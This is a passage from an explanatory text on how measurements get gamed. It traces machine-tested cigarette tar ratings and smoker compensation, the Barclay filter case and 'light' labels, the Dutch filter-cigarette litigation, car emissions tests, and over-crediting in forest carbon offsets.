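People may smoke differently in a laboratory, so researchers also measure cotinine, a substance that the body makes from nicotine. Martin Jarvis and colleagues reported such measurements in 2001 for about 2,000 English smokers in a representative national survey. People whose brands averaged 0.14 milligrams of nicotine in the machine test took in an estimated 1.17 milligrams per cigarette. Those whose brands averaged 0.91 milligrams took in an estimated 1.31. The first group's machine rating was 85 per cent lower than the second's, but its estimated intake was 11 per cent lower.

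Industry scientists believed that the difference in intake between higher-rated and lower-rated cigarettes was larger. *Cigarette Design Technologies Reduce Smoke Yield and Expand Consumer Choices*, David Townsend's chapter based on a 1994 conference talk, set out the companies' case and is printed with the discussion that followed. Donald deBethizy, who spoke alongside Townsend, relied on a study that measured all the nicotine 33 smokers excreted in 24 hours, and argued that people who smoked lower-rated cigarettes absorbed less. Neal Benowitz, a nicotine researcher, replied that in more than 2,000 people, cotinine fell only from about 325 with higher-rated brands to about 225 with very low-rated ones, a drop of less than a third. DeBethizy admitted that smokers of the lowest-rated brands seemed to absorb more than the FTC figures predicted, and Benowitz admitted that compensation was not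 complete. Given the sizes of the two studies, Benowitz had the stronger case about how far the ratings misled, but smokers who switched to the very lowest brands probably took in somewhat less nicotine.

A modest fall in nicotine would matter if it led to fewer deaths. Jeffrey Harris and colleagues tested this in 2004 with an American Cancer Society survey that had followed about 940,000 adults from 1982 to 1988. Smokers of brands rated at 7 milligrams of tar or less died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of brands rated at 15 to 21. The rate for smokers of unfiltered cigarettes rated at 22 or more was 44 per cent higher among men and 64 per cent higher among women. The earliest reductions, away from very strong unfiltered cigarettes, may therefore have saved some lives, but the later ones, which companies advertised as "light" and "ultra light", apparently did not. People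 who choose light cigarettes also tend to worry more about their health, which should have made those brands look safer than they were.

The National Cancer Institute's *Monograph 13* (2001), which contains the chapter on cigarette design, had already reached the harsher conclusion in its summary that fifty years of evidence did not show a public health benefit from changes in cigarette design. Average tar readings had fallen from about 37 milligrams in 1954 to 12 in 1998, yet lung cancer kept rising among older smokers. This trend is weak evidence by itself, because lung cancer reflects decades of past smoking, but it agrees with the studies of individual smokers. The reviewers also found that some carcinogens in the smoke had increased as manufacturing changed.

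A further worry was that the ratings might do harm. Many people switched to light cigarettes out of concern for their health, and there was some evidence that switching made them less likely to quit. Smokers who would have quit but switched to a lower-rated cigarette instead were worse off because of the rating.

### The Barclay dispute

Other cigarette companies complained when Brown & Williamson widened the gap between machine readings and what smokers inhaled too far. In 1980 it spent $150 million launching Barclay, a cigarette rated at 1 milligram of tar, which took more than 1 per cent of the American market within six months of its national release. Four grooves ran along the filter to the mouth end and carried fresh air separately from the smoke. The machine gripped the filter so lightly that the grooves stayed open, but a smoker's lips and fingers squashed or blocked them.

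Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues (2005), in *An extremely compensatible cigarette by design*, searched the companies' internal documents to find out who knew this and when. In December 1978 the filter's inventor told colleagues they seemed to have a cigarette with "low deliveries on machine smoking and much higher deliveries when people smoke it". He suggested hard puffing might be collapsing the grooves. In March 1980, months before Barclay went on sale, the company's research director drafted a plan that called for a way to make compensation harder if the product attracted too much criticism.

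Its four main rivals worked out the design within weeks after it appeared in test markets. Several considered copying it, and Philip Morris started a project to do so, though Kozlowski and his co-authors found no evidence that any copy went on sale. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds then complained to the FTC.

Brown & Williamson responded with measurements of smokers' blood, which it said showed that Barclay smokers took in no more than smokers of other 1-milligram brands. Three outside experts independently reviewed both sides' evidence for the FTC. All three found that Barclay gave smokers substantially more tar than other cigarettes with the same rating, and they estimated the correct figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. In June 1982 the FTC told the company to stop relying on the FTC method for Barclay's tar claims. The company kept advertising 1 milligram but changed the small print to cite "a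 recognized method used by B & W and supported by independent laboratories" instead of the FTC method.

The FTC sued, and in 1985 Bork and his fellow judges upheld the finding that the claim was deceptive although literally true. They sent back the trial judge's order because it was broader than necessary. The trial judge had let the company keep calling Barclay "99% tar free", since consumers took the phrase only as a general claim of low tar.

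The case also raised doubts about the FTC's own rating system. Barclay did produce about 1 milligram of tar on the machine, and the FTC objected that other 1-milligram cigarettes gave smokers less. But those cigarettes also gave a determined smoker far more tar than the machine measured. When researchers covered the ventilation holes of one conventional brand, Cambridge, and took larger and more frequent puffs, its reading rose from 0.8 to 11.7 milligrams. The trial judge accepted that Brown & Williamson had raised serious questions about the whole system, but kept it because it gave some useful comparison and nobody had offered a better one. Removing Barclay, the worst offender, may have made the remaining ratings look more trustworthy than they were.

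### What officials hoped and what companies knew

The FTC later explained that when it approved the test in 1966, most public health officials believed that less tar could mean less lung cancer, and the agency wanted to give smokers uniform figures for comparing cigarettes. Scientists and the press had been calling for lower-tar cigarettes since the late 1950s, and the companies supplied them. It would therefore be unfair to treat the rating system as a fraud from the start.

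Townsend also argued that the test was only ever a way of comparing brands. He reported machine tests of four cigarettes, one from each strength category, with puffs of 35, 45 and 55 mL taken every 60, 45 or 30 seconds. Every reading rose as the machine smoked harder, but the order of the four cigarettes stayed the same. He compared tar ratings to official mileage figures for cars, which few drivers match exactly but buyers can still use to pick the more economical car.

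This is right about the machine, but it assumes that people smoke every brand in the same way, and smokers of light cigarettes smoke them more intensely. The ranking of the cigarettes is also less stable than four cigarettes suggest. *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports tests by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, on all the filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. RIVM used the WHO Intense method, in which the machine takes larger and more frequent puffs and the ventilation holes are blocked. It compared the results with manufacturers' figures from the ISO method, the international counterpart of the FTC test.

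| Brand | Tar by the ISO method (mg) | Tar by the WHO Intense method (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Davidoff Silver | 3 | 19 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |

With the holes shut, the three Marlboros stay in the same order, but the tenfold difference in tar between Red and Prime shrinks to less than twofold. Karelia S crème has less than a third of Marlboro Red's tar with the holes open and slightly more than Red with them shut. Shutting every hole is a severe test, since many smokers cover few or none, so neither column measures what a typical person inhales. The second column does show how much of a low rating depends on the holes.

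The companies knew much of this long before the public did. In the 1970s, two Philip Morris studies each recorded a smoker who drew nearly 1,400 mL from a Carlton cigarette, almost five times what the machine would draw. A 1978 industry document described a "marketing opportunity" in a cigarette that would give low readings on the machine but deliver more to someone who puffed harder.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against the major cigarette companies in a racketeering case brought by the US government. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Leibowitz* (FTC, 2008) quotes her finding that the companies "internally recognized that low tar cigarettes are not less harmful than full-flavor cigarettes". She also found that they had promoted low tar cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking and protect their revenues, and had withheld from health officials and regulators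 the full extent of what they knew about compensation. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

Her findings weaken the defence that officials in the 1960s also expected low-tar cigarettes to help. That belief was honest, though largely wrong, and a company could have shared it. Once its own researchers had found how smokers compensated, an honest company would have told the FTC and helped to replace the test. The companies kept the results to themselves and went on advertising the numbers.

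### From "light" to gold

The FTC's 1966 guidance allowed companies to state a cigarette's tar and nicotine yields if they had tested them by the approved method and made no health claims. Companies then treated the guidance as official approval of much more, which the agency had not intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on the guidance when it held that Philip Morris was not liable for its "light" labels. The industry had devised the terms, and no government agency had defined them. "Light" generally meant a tar reading of 15 milligrams or less, and "ultra light" meant 6 or less. A manufacturer could therefore move a brand into the light category by lowering its reading from 16 to 15, a change that would hardly affect anyone's health.

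The FTC withdrew the guidance in November 2008. Lorillard Tobacco Company (2008) had opposed this, arguing that the guidance gave companies clarity and a level playing field, and that the agency first needed solid evidence that the figures misled consumers. The withdrawal stopped companies from citing the FTC's method as if the agency endorsed it. Companies could still publish tar figures that were truthful and not misleading, and the withdrawal did not restrict the use of the word "light". The FTC (2008) noted that the guidance had never protected deceptive claims. A few weeks after the withdrawal, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not prevent smokers from suing over "light" claims under state law.

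The European Union banned "light", "mild" and similar terms from cigarette packs in 2003, and the United States did so in 2010. Companies replaced these terms with colours. In the United States, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold and Marlboro Ultra Lights became Marlboro Silver, in packs that looked much as before. The livestock guidance had allowed the same kind of relabelling.

Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert examined the American ban on "light" labels in a 2014 article in *Tobacco Control*. A year after the ban, 92 per cent of surveyed smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, 68 per cent correctly named its pack colour, and sales of the former "lights" had not changed. Companies had assigned the old levels of filter ventilation to the new colours.

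These findings do not prove that the ban failed completely. Smokers need some way to ask for a particular product, and they can recognise a pack without believing that it is safer. New smokers may also be less misled by "gold" than they would have been by "light". But the ban was meant to correct the false belief that light cigarettes are safer, and most existing smokers only had to learn a new name for the same cigarettes.

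### The Dutch case against ventilated filters

EU law limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, as measured by a smoking machine using the ISO method, which leaves the filter's ventilation holes open. In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to apply the limits to cigarettes as people actually smoke them and to order those that exceeded the limits off the market. The authority refused because the law prescribed the ISO method.

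The campaigners did well at first. In 2022 the European Court of Justice held that the method was valid and binding on manufacturers, but not on the general public, because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its official journal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Filter cigarettes* press release, 2022). The court in Rotterdam then sided with the foundation, finding that until the European Commission produced a suitable method, there was no guarantee that filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands met the limits (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The RIVM tests of the following year supported that view, as every brand exceeded the tar and carbon monoxide limits and only three met the nicotine limit.

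Tobacco manufacturers, the safety authority and the Dutch government all appealed. The government did so even though the responsible minister had told parliament that the ministry wanted to act forcefully against these cigarettes but needed a firm legal basis. In April 2026 the European court ruled against the foundation on its main argument, finding that people must have free access to standards of this kind but that everyone in the case had been able to read them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation therefore could not rely on any other method.

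On 13 October 2026 the Dutch appeal tribunal for trade and industry applied that ruling and overturned the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that the decision is final. The authority may continue testing cigarettes with the holes open.

Neither court decided that the ISO method shows what smokers inhale. RIVM's first study, which covered 100 brands, had recommended replacing the method and noted that the tobacco industry strongly influenced the committee behind it. In 2022 the European court answered a similar objection by holding that industry participation alone did not make the standard invalid. Writing the test into law has made the limits enforceable but has also made a known fault harder to correct, because only EU legislation can now change the method. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just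 keep on cheating?*, a campaigners' response to the April ruling, therefore calls on the European Commission to act.

### Car makers and the laboratory test

Townsend's comparison with cars was more apt than he can have intended. In 1998 the European car makers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995, as measured in a laboratory test. They missed the target, and in 2009 the EU replaced the pledge with a binding limit. Some of the reduction they did achieve appeared only in the test results. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40 per cent more by 2015. Manufacturers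 had learned to use the test's tolerances, for example in how they prepared the car, and to fit technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Much of the gap opened after the limit became law, so it cannot be explained only by the pledge being voluntary. As Goodhart's law would predict, the test became a less reliable guide to road emissions as more came to depend on it.

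## Forest carbon credits and the baseline problem

A forest carbon credit depends on how many trees people would have cut down without the project, which nobody can measure. The tar and fuel tests gave misleading readings, but anyone with the right machine could repeat them.

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project developer reports having avoided or removed. A company that has promised to cut its emissions can buy credits and subtract them from what it still emits. Credits used this way are called offsets. If a credit does not represent a real reduction, the company meets its pledge only on paper, because the tonne it subtracted is still added to the atmosphere.

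Much of the research on credit quality concerns projects to prevent tropical deforestation, known as REDD+ ("reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation"). A developer might pay for patrols or help farmers earn more from land they have already cleared, and recover the cost by selling credits. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, these projects supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits (excluding farming) sold in 2021. Verra, an American non-profit, runs the standard used to certify the most REDD+ projects. It approves the calculation methods, requires an audit by a firm that the developer usually pays, and issues the credits.

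### From standing trees to credits

The developer forecasts how many hectares of the project forest people would clear without the project. This forecast is the baseline. After a few years, the developer uses satellite images to measure how many hectares people actually cleared, subtracts that from the baseline, and multiplies the difference by the carbon dioxide that clearing one hectare releases.

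Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares of forest, and the project area loses 300. Truly comparable forest without a project loses 400 hectares over the same years, and each cleared hectare releases 500 tonnes.

| | As the developer calculates it | Against comparable forest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the project (hectares) | 1,000 | 400 |
| Loss with the project (hectares) | 300 | 300 |
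| Loss prevented (hectares) | 700 | 100 |
| Carbon dioxide per hectare (tonnes) | 500 | 500 |
| Credits before deductions | 350,000 | 50,000 |

The developer measured the 300 hectares correctly and used the right carbon figure. The only error is in the forecast, but because of it, six out of seven credits represent no avoided emissions.

Two deductions follow, one of them for leakage, which is clearing that the project displaces instead of preventing. Farmers turned away by patrols may clear land elsewhere, or higher timber prices may encourage logging in another district. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, cite a review of 75 projects in which developers deducted an average of 2.6 per cent for displaced activity and 4.4 per cent for market effects. They contrast this with an average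 of 39.6 per cent in research on the forest sector generally, where estimates ranged from below zero to 100 per cent.

The other deduction is a reserve against later loss, since a forest that earned credits this year may burn next year. Fires that began in August 2026, for example, burned more than a quarter of Rimba Raya in Indonesia, the world's fifth-largest offset project, according to an analysis by the research group CarbonPlan reported in Lang (2026), *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned*. Verra keeps a share of every project's credits in a common pool, which works like insurance. West and colleagues consider the contributions too small, and point out that nobody remains answerable for the carbon once a project ends.

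In the example, deducting 7 per cent for leakage leaves 325,500 credits. If a tenth of those go into the reserve, the developer can sell 292,950. These deductions are too small to correct a baseline that is two and a half times too high. A more realistic leakage rate of 39.6 per cent would also reduce the true benefit from 50,000 tonnes to 30,200.

Comparable forest also shows whether a project has additionality, which the dye works' payment for unspread slurry lacked. In the example, 100 of the 700 hectares are additional, because people would have cleared them if nobody had paid for the project. If comparable forest had also lost 300 hectares, none would be additional, even though the trees were standing and the patrols were working. Remote forest is especially likely to fail this test because few people want to clear it, which makes it cheap to protect but means that protecting it changes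 little.

### How a baseline grows

A developer cannot easily forecast clearing from the project forest's own history. The land has to be forest when the project starts, so it has hardly any history of clearing. Verra's older methods therefore required developers to measure past clearing in a wider reference area and project it forward.

Suppose the forest in the example covers 20,000 hectares and the forecast runs for five years. In equally remote forest, people clear 80 hectares a year for every 20,000, which gives a baseline of 400 hectares. If the developer picks a reference area with a road through it, where people clear 200 hectares a year for every 20,000, the baseline becomes 1,000. A well-matched area would also give 1,000 if the developer measured it during a decade when people were clearing forest two and a half times as fast as they do now.

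*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared reference areas with project forests for 17 projects. Although the reference area for Project 958 in Peru was just outside the project boundary, it was on average 13.8 hours' travel from health care, the study's measure of remoteness, against 25.5 hours for the project forest. It was also 78 per cent forest, against 95 per cent. Across the 17 projects, reference areas lost a median of 0.69 per cent of their forest a year during the project period, compared with 0.41 per cent for carefully matched areas. With so few projects, the difference in forest loss could be due to chance, but the differences in remoteness and forest cover were statistically significant.

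Brazil shows how the choice of historical period affects a baseline. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 as the government tightened its controls. Baselines that extended the earlier trend were therefore too high, and developers could claim credit for a fall that public policy had caused. West, Börner and colleagues, in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), found overstated baselines in every project there that had relied on historical trends. Verra let developers keep a baseline for ten years before they had to revise it. Historical baselines can also be too low, when fires or other new threats raise clearing above its historical level.

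Developers could also choose among several approved methods for setting baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, applied the four main methods to four operating projects. For a given project, the highest baseline they could construct was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Two of the methods generally required the reference area to be within 10 per cent of the project on features such as slope and elevation, another allowed 20 or 30 per cent, and the fourth set no limit.

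The two most popular methods also used a risk map. The developer forecast clearing for a whole region, assigned it to the patches of forest most at risk, and counted the clearing that fell inside the project boundary. Equally defensible maps can place very different amounts of clearing inside that boundary. Developers had to prepare several maps and use the most accurate, but the 2025 article by West and colleagues cites a check of nine projects in which the best model scored 11.7 per cent for accuracy and three scored below 1 per cent.

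Swinfield and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these choices. In their 17 projects, developers claimed to have prevented the loss of a median 0.95 per cent of the forest each year. A matched comparison gave 0.18 per cent. Substituting the developers' reference areas, measured with the same satellite data, raised this to 0.64. Adjusting for the developers' own forest maps, which probably showed less clearing than the satellite data, lowered it to 0.35. The researchers attributed the difference between 0.35 and 0.95 to the forecasting models. They acknowledge that this breakdown is very uncertain, but it suggests that the forecasts inflated the claims at least as much as the choice of reference area did.

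Baselines can be too high even when developers are honest. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some developers extrapolated alarming trends in good faith, that fixed baselines went out of date, and that other developers may have inflated theirs to sell more credits. Some evidence supports the last explanation. Swinfield and colleagues cite research in which developers tended to choose whichever approved method gave the higher figure, and found that a different approved method would often have produced a more credible one. But picking the most generous permitted method breaks no rule, and an auditor who checks the calculation against that method will find nothing wrong.

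### Synthetic controls

Researchers can improve on a forecast by waiting to see what happens in similar forest. The difficulty is that no single forest matches the project closely enough. The synthetic control method gets around this by blending several forests that have no project, giving each a weight, so that the blend tracks the project forest's record before the project began. The blend then stands in for the counterfactual, as in this simplified case:

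| Hectares lost | Forest A | Forest B | Half A, half B | Project forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the start | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Two years before | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| One year before | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| First year of the project | 70 | 90 | 80 | 60 |

The average loss in comparison forests A and B matches the project forest's loss in each of the three years before the project, although neither forest matches it alone. In the project's first year, the average loss is 80 hectares and the project forest loses 60, so the project saved an estimated 20 hectares. Changes in beef prices or government inspections during the project also affect A and B, so the comparison reflects them, whereas a forecast made years earlier would not.

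Researchers also match the forests on features such as slope and distance from towns. They usually run two checks. In the validation test, they build the blend from only the early pre-project years and see whether it predicts the later ones. In the placebo test, they apply the same procedure to forests that never had a project. Any "effect" there must be error, and a project that works should show a larger effect.

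West and his co-authors used synthetic controls in their 2020 study of 12 Brazilian projects. The controls reproduced earlier clearing reasonably well for 10 of them. Four project forests consistently lost less than their controls, but only Maísa did so by more than the placebo tests would produce by chance. Even there, nearly 40 per cent of the credits issued may not have been additional. The team cautioned that the controls were imperfect matches and that some projects may have needed more time to show an effect.

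Suruí, in an indigenous territory, was the only project whose baseline was lower than the forest loss in its synthetic control. Its developers worked out the baseline with local people and a model of the community's land use, instead of extending a historical trend. But the project could not keep out illegal loggers and miners, and it lost a great deal of forest.

The 2023 study covered 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the preprint, six sites showed some evidence of additional reductions, with the best results in Peru; the published version raised the number to eight. For the 18 projects with enough data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, and West and colleagues estimated that about 5.5 million, or 6 per cent, would represent real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from those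 projects to offset emissions, nearly three times the estimated benefit.

A larger study, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found better but still poor results. It applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries and estimated that 13.2 per cent of tradable credits represented real reductions. Some projects had more than one site, making 66 units in all. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity institute where one of the researchers works, forest loss was significantly lower than in the controls in 21 units, about a third, and higher in 11, about a sixth. Some Brazilian projects achieved large reductions. In Colombia, most projects claimed a risk of clearing more than ten times the researchers' estimate.

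Despite these figures, the projects did have some effect. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and others reported in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022) that 40 projects had reduced deforestation by 47 per cent over five years compared with matched patches of forest. West and colleagues noted that this meant a fall from about 0.4 to 0.2 per cent of the forest a year, similar in size to their own estimates for Peru and Africa. A project that halves a small loss can still save far less forest than it claims if its baseline predicted a large loss.

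Swinfield and colleagues combined six such evaluations, covering 44 projects. Clearing was lower than in the controls in 36 of them, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Overall, developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported, or about four times as much if the nine largest issuers are excluded. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed too little. Julia Jones, a co-author, concludes in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". That is good news for people who give money to protect forests, but it doesn't help a company that has subtracted the credits from its emissions, because the tonnes that were never avoided are in the atmosphere.

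### Credits from other kinds of project

Some other types of carbon credit perform worse than avoided deforestation. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects of six types, covering 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions.

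| Type of project | Share of credits estimated to be real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Fuel-efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

The reasons for the shortfall vary. Wind farms earn most of their money from electricity, so the decision to build one seldom depends on income from credits. Chinese wind farms that sold credits under a United Nations scheme were no less profitable than those that did not, which suggests that investors would have built them anyway. American forest credits fell short because of which owners joined. The rules set the baseline at the regional average carbon stock for each forest type, so owners who had been cutting less than average for decades could earn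 credits without changing anything.

Cookstove projects often rely on surveys of how much people use the new stove. A randomised trial with 187 Indian households found no significant saving of firewood, and 40 per cent of those who received a new stove kept using the old one as well.

Probst and colleagues entered zero where the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, but those studies could have missed a small real effect. The headline figure also depends heavily on which projects researchers have examined. Estimates for individual projects are even less reliable. West's and Guizar-Coutiño's teams both assessed the same 26 forest projects. Their overall estimates were 10.5 and 18.5 per cent, and the correlation between their project-by-project results was only 0.4. Both teams found that most of the credits were not real, but a buyer could not safely use either set of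 results to decide which project to trust.

### The industry's objections

Verra, the project developer Permian Global and a group of forest scientists all published rebuttals of the 2023 study. Each had some stake in the outcome. Several of the scientists worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. Their interests are a reason to check their arguments, but several of the arguments are sound.

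In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), Verra objected that West and colleagues had analysed only 24 of the 93 registered projects, too few to condemn all of them. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, added that the sample was not random, since it came from six chosen countries. These criticisms were fair in 2023, but larger studies have since reached conclusions similar to those of West and colleagues. Swinfield and colleagues reviewed 44 projects, 45 per cent of those that had issued credits by 2020. These were not a random sample either, because researchers could include only projects with usable records.

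Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. West's team had compared its estimates with the roughly 89 million credits that developers forecast, although Verra had issued only about 65 million. It had also included clearing from before the projects began when it calculated how many tonnes to count for each hectare saved. By the critics' arithmetic, correcting both errors would raise the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, which would still leave about nine in ten without support.

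Their criticism of the forest data is potentially much more damaging. West and colleagues used Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite map that its own makers warn against using for exact measurements of area. Suppose the map detects a share *D* of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *F* of standing forest as cleared. For a forest of area *A* in which people clear *C* hectares, the map shows *DC* + *F*(*A* − *C*). Subtract one forest from another of the same size and the *FA* terms cancel, leaving

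(*C*₁ − *C*₂)(*D* − *F*).

The map therefore multiplies every true difference by *D* − *F*. In wet tropical forest, where *D* is 0.83 and *F* is 0.002, it understates a project's benefit by 17 per cent. In the drier woodlands of southern Africa, where one study found values of 0.19 and 0.08, it understates the benefit by 89 per cent, so the 100 hectares saved in the worked example would appear as 11.

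The wet-forest correction would only lift 9.8 per cent to about 12. Swinfield and colleagues also tested moist forests more directly, comparing a different satellite record, the European Union's map of tropical moist forest, with the developers' own figures for 36 projects. The European map showed more clearing inside the projects, a median of 0.26 per cent a year against the developers' 0.17, and evaluations that used it also found too many credits. The team could not compare the two inside the reference areas, because project documents rarely give the figures. A map of moist forest is also of little use for assessing dry African woodland, so the objection still applies there, and estimates for projects in Tanzania and Zambia deserve less confidence than those for Peru.

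Critics objected most to the choice of controls. West's team picked its comparison forests from circles placed at random across a whole country. Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)* traced the controls for Project 856, in the mountain forest of Colombia's Pacific side, and found that the one with the greatest weight was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon. Mitchard and colleagues examined a Congolese project in dense rainforest and found that three of its four controls were in savanna woodland. The project forest lay entirely inside a logging concession, and the project's purpose was to prevent that logging, but none of the controls had any concession.

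They also showed that the validation test was lenient. A blend passed if its clearing differed from the project's by less than 0.5 per cent of the project's area. Ten of the forests had lost less than that in total before their projects began, so their blends could be wrong by 100 per cent and still pass. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 blends failed. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one step that West's team had used to select controls, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 hectares more than its control.

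These are serious faults in the 2023 study, and they are consistent with the weak agreement between teams on individual projects. But a bad control can bias an estimate in either direction, so the faults alone don't show that the projects did better than West's team estimated. To show that, critics need a reason why controls would systematically face less threat of clearing than project forests. Verra argues that developers choose forest under significant threat, which they document by analysing what drives clearing in the surrounding region, and that the method West's team used probably picked controls under little or no threat.

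Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. A confounder here is a factor that influences both where developers set up projects and how fast people clear the forest. The team borrowed its approach from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, in which the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both. Jerome Cornfield and others calculated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link, and found that it would have to be implausibly strong.

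For forests, the strongest known factor is remoteness. The team took 23 projects whose developers had together claimed 3.9 times as much saved forest as the new estimates supported, and asked how many of the claims could be right if a hidden factor had skewed the estimates. Five claims didn't depend on such a factor because they were already below the estimates.

| Assumed strength of the hidden factor | Claims it could account for, out of 23 |
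|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 |
| As strong as remoteness | 10 |
| Twice as strong | 15 |
| Three times as strong | 17 |

Whether the result holds depends on how plausible it is that a hidden factor has twice the effect of remoteness. The researchers know of no such factor, and nobody in the industry has named one. A hidden local threat may well explain some individual projects, but it would have to be extraordinary to explain the total.

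Verra's broadest complaint was that synthetic controls are no more accurate than developers' baselines, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. In 2025 West and colleagues agreed that no single method is definitive, but disputed Verra's claim that developers' baselines rest on local knowledge. They said nearly all come from satellite images, with no input from local people. Permian Global sensibly proposed testing the approaches on forests where the answer is known. According to Swinfield and colleagues, tests on simulated landscapes have since supported the approaches that independent researchers use. Verra's complaint also overlooks that developers earn more from a higher baseline, while independent researchers have no such interest in a lower one.

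### New baselines and a quality label

Verra released a new method for avoided deforestation, VM0048, in 2023. Developers no longer choose their own reference areas. Baselines now start from the average yearly forest loss across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over the previous five or six years. Data providers with no financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis, and the expected loss is divided among the jurisdiction's forests according to a risk map. This removes much of the freedom that led to inflated baselines under the old methods.

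The new method still relies on a forecast. Suppose it assigns 500 hectares of expected loss to the forest in the worked example. The developer could claim 200 hectares, or 100,000 credits before deductions, which is far better than 350,000. But if clearing slows by a fifth across the jurisdiction and comparable forest loses only 400 hectares, the claim is still double the true benefit. Swinfield and colleagues report that actual losses have differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 per cent. These errors might cancel out across many projects if developers joined at random, but not if developers or governments tend to join when they expect clearing to fall.

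The new method has also been slow to arrive. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reported that provisional maps for three Brazilian states came out in December 2024 and that other countries would have to wait. By January 2026, Verra (2026) had released maps for six jurisdictions. In April, Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) described the first credits as about to appear, so there are no results yet by which to judge the method.

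The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality benchmarks, has created a label for credits that meet its Core Carbon Principles. The council assesses calculation methods, and Lesprom's *Forest preservation credits gain approval as ICVCM endorses Verra methodologies* reports that it approved VM0048. The label helps buyers avoid the old methods, but it can certify only that a project used an approved forecast, not that the forecast was accurate.

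Other labelled methods come closer to that. For managed forests, Verra's VM0045 compares each project with similar plots in a national forest inventory and updates the baseline as those plots change, which is roughly what synthetic controls do. In December 2025, Verra (2025) issued the first 18,326 labelled credits under this method to a scheme for family-owned woods in the Appalachians. In April 2026, Verra (2026) approved 230,120 credits for a Brazilian tree-planting project under VM0047, which also takes its baseline from observed land. By comparison, developers of the older projects that Tang and colleagues studied had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, and buyers had used 127 million of them.

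Swinfield and colleagues want the same approach for avoided deforestation, with credits issued only after a comparison with what happened in similar forest. A developer could then protect a forest well and still earn little because clearing had slowed everywhere, a risk that the old baselines removed. Investors would dislike that risk, and credits would cost more. If the project in the worked example needs $1.75 million to operate, it can cover that by selling 350,000 credits at $5 each or 50,000 at $35. A company planning to offset its emissions at $5 a credit would have to pay seven times as much or emit less.

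## Choosing what counts as a company's emissions

A company has to offset only the emissions it counts. Before it buys any credits, it decides which emissions are its own, how to measure the emissions from its electricity, and which year to compare them with. These decisions can change its total by millions of tonnes.

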